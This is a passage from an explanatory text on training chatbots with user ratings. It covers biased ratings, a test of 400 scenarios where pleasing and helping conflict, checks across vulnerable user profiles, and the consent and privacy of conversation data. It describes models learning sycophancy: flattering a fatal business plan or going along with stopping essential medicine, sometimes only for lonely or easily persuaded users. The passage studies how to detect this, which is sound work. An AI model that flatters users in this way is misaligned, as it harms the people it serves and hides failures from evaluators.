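At $12 per careful check, 1,600 checks cost $19,200. In the last row, users reward the wrong answer more often than the right one, so collecting more of their ratings would reinforce that bias. Reversing the ratings wouldn't be safe, because the model would learn to oppose whatever users like. The team should buy labels for these conversations instead. It should also limit how many ratings it uses from any one person and repeat the check after each major update, since a new model may have learned to please users without helping them.

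A model can over-optimize for ratings even when they are weighted. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding an answer for its predicted Love reactions only if it already has a high helpfulness score. A cheerful goodbye would then earn a reward when a conversation is ending but not when the user has just asked a question.

Before releasing a model trained this way, the team should test it on situations where pleasing the user and helping the user require different answers. It could write 400 of these, such as a person who wants praise for a business plan with a fatal flaw, or one who feels well and wants to stop an essential medicine. Suppose the old model gives the pleasing but harmful answer in 12% of them and the new model does so in 20%. The standard error of the difference is about 2.6 percentage points, so the change is probably real, and the team should hold back the release even if the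 A/B test went very well.

The team should run each situation several times with different descriptions of the user, including people who seem lonely, dependent on the model or easily persuaded, and compare the answers these users receive to the same question. If a model misbehaves only with 2% of users, a random sample of 400 conversations will include about eight with those users, too few to change the average noticeably.

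### Consent and privacy

People tell chatbots about their health, their relationships and their employers, and few of them expect a contractor to read it. WildChat asked its users to agree. Meta removed identifying details from the data for its Love experiment but relied on the chatbot's terms of service, which many users may never have read. A team that plans to show conversations to labellers should ask for specific permission, remove names and other identifying details first, and let people withdraw.

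Removing names doesn't always make a conversation anonymous, since an account of an unusual illness or a dispute at a small company can identify someone. A team that only needs to know what kinds of failure occur can avoid almost all human reading of the conversations. Sharma and colleagues had AI models classify the conversations and summarize groups of similar ones, so the researchers could study patterns without reading individual users' messages. The team can then pay specialists to write new conversations with the same kinds of problem. This costs more than using the originals, but it can cover cases that a dataset built only from volunteers' chats would tend to miss, because people with the most sensitive problems are probably the least likely to share theirs.
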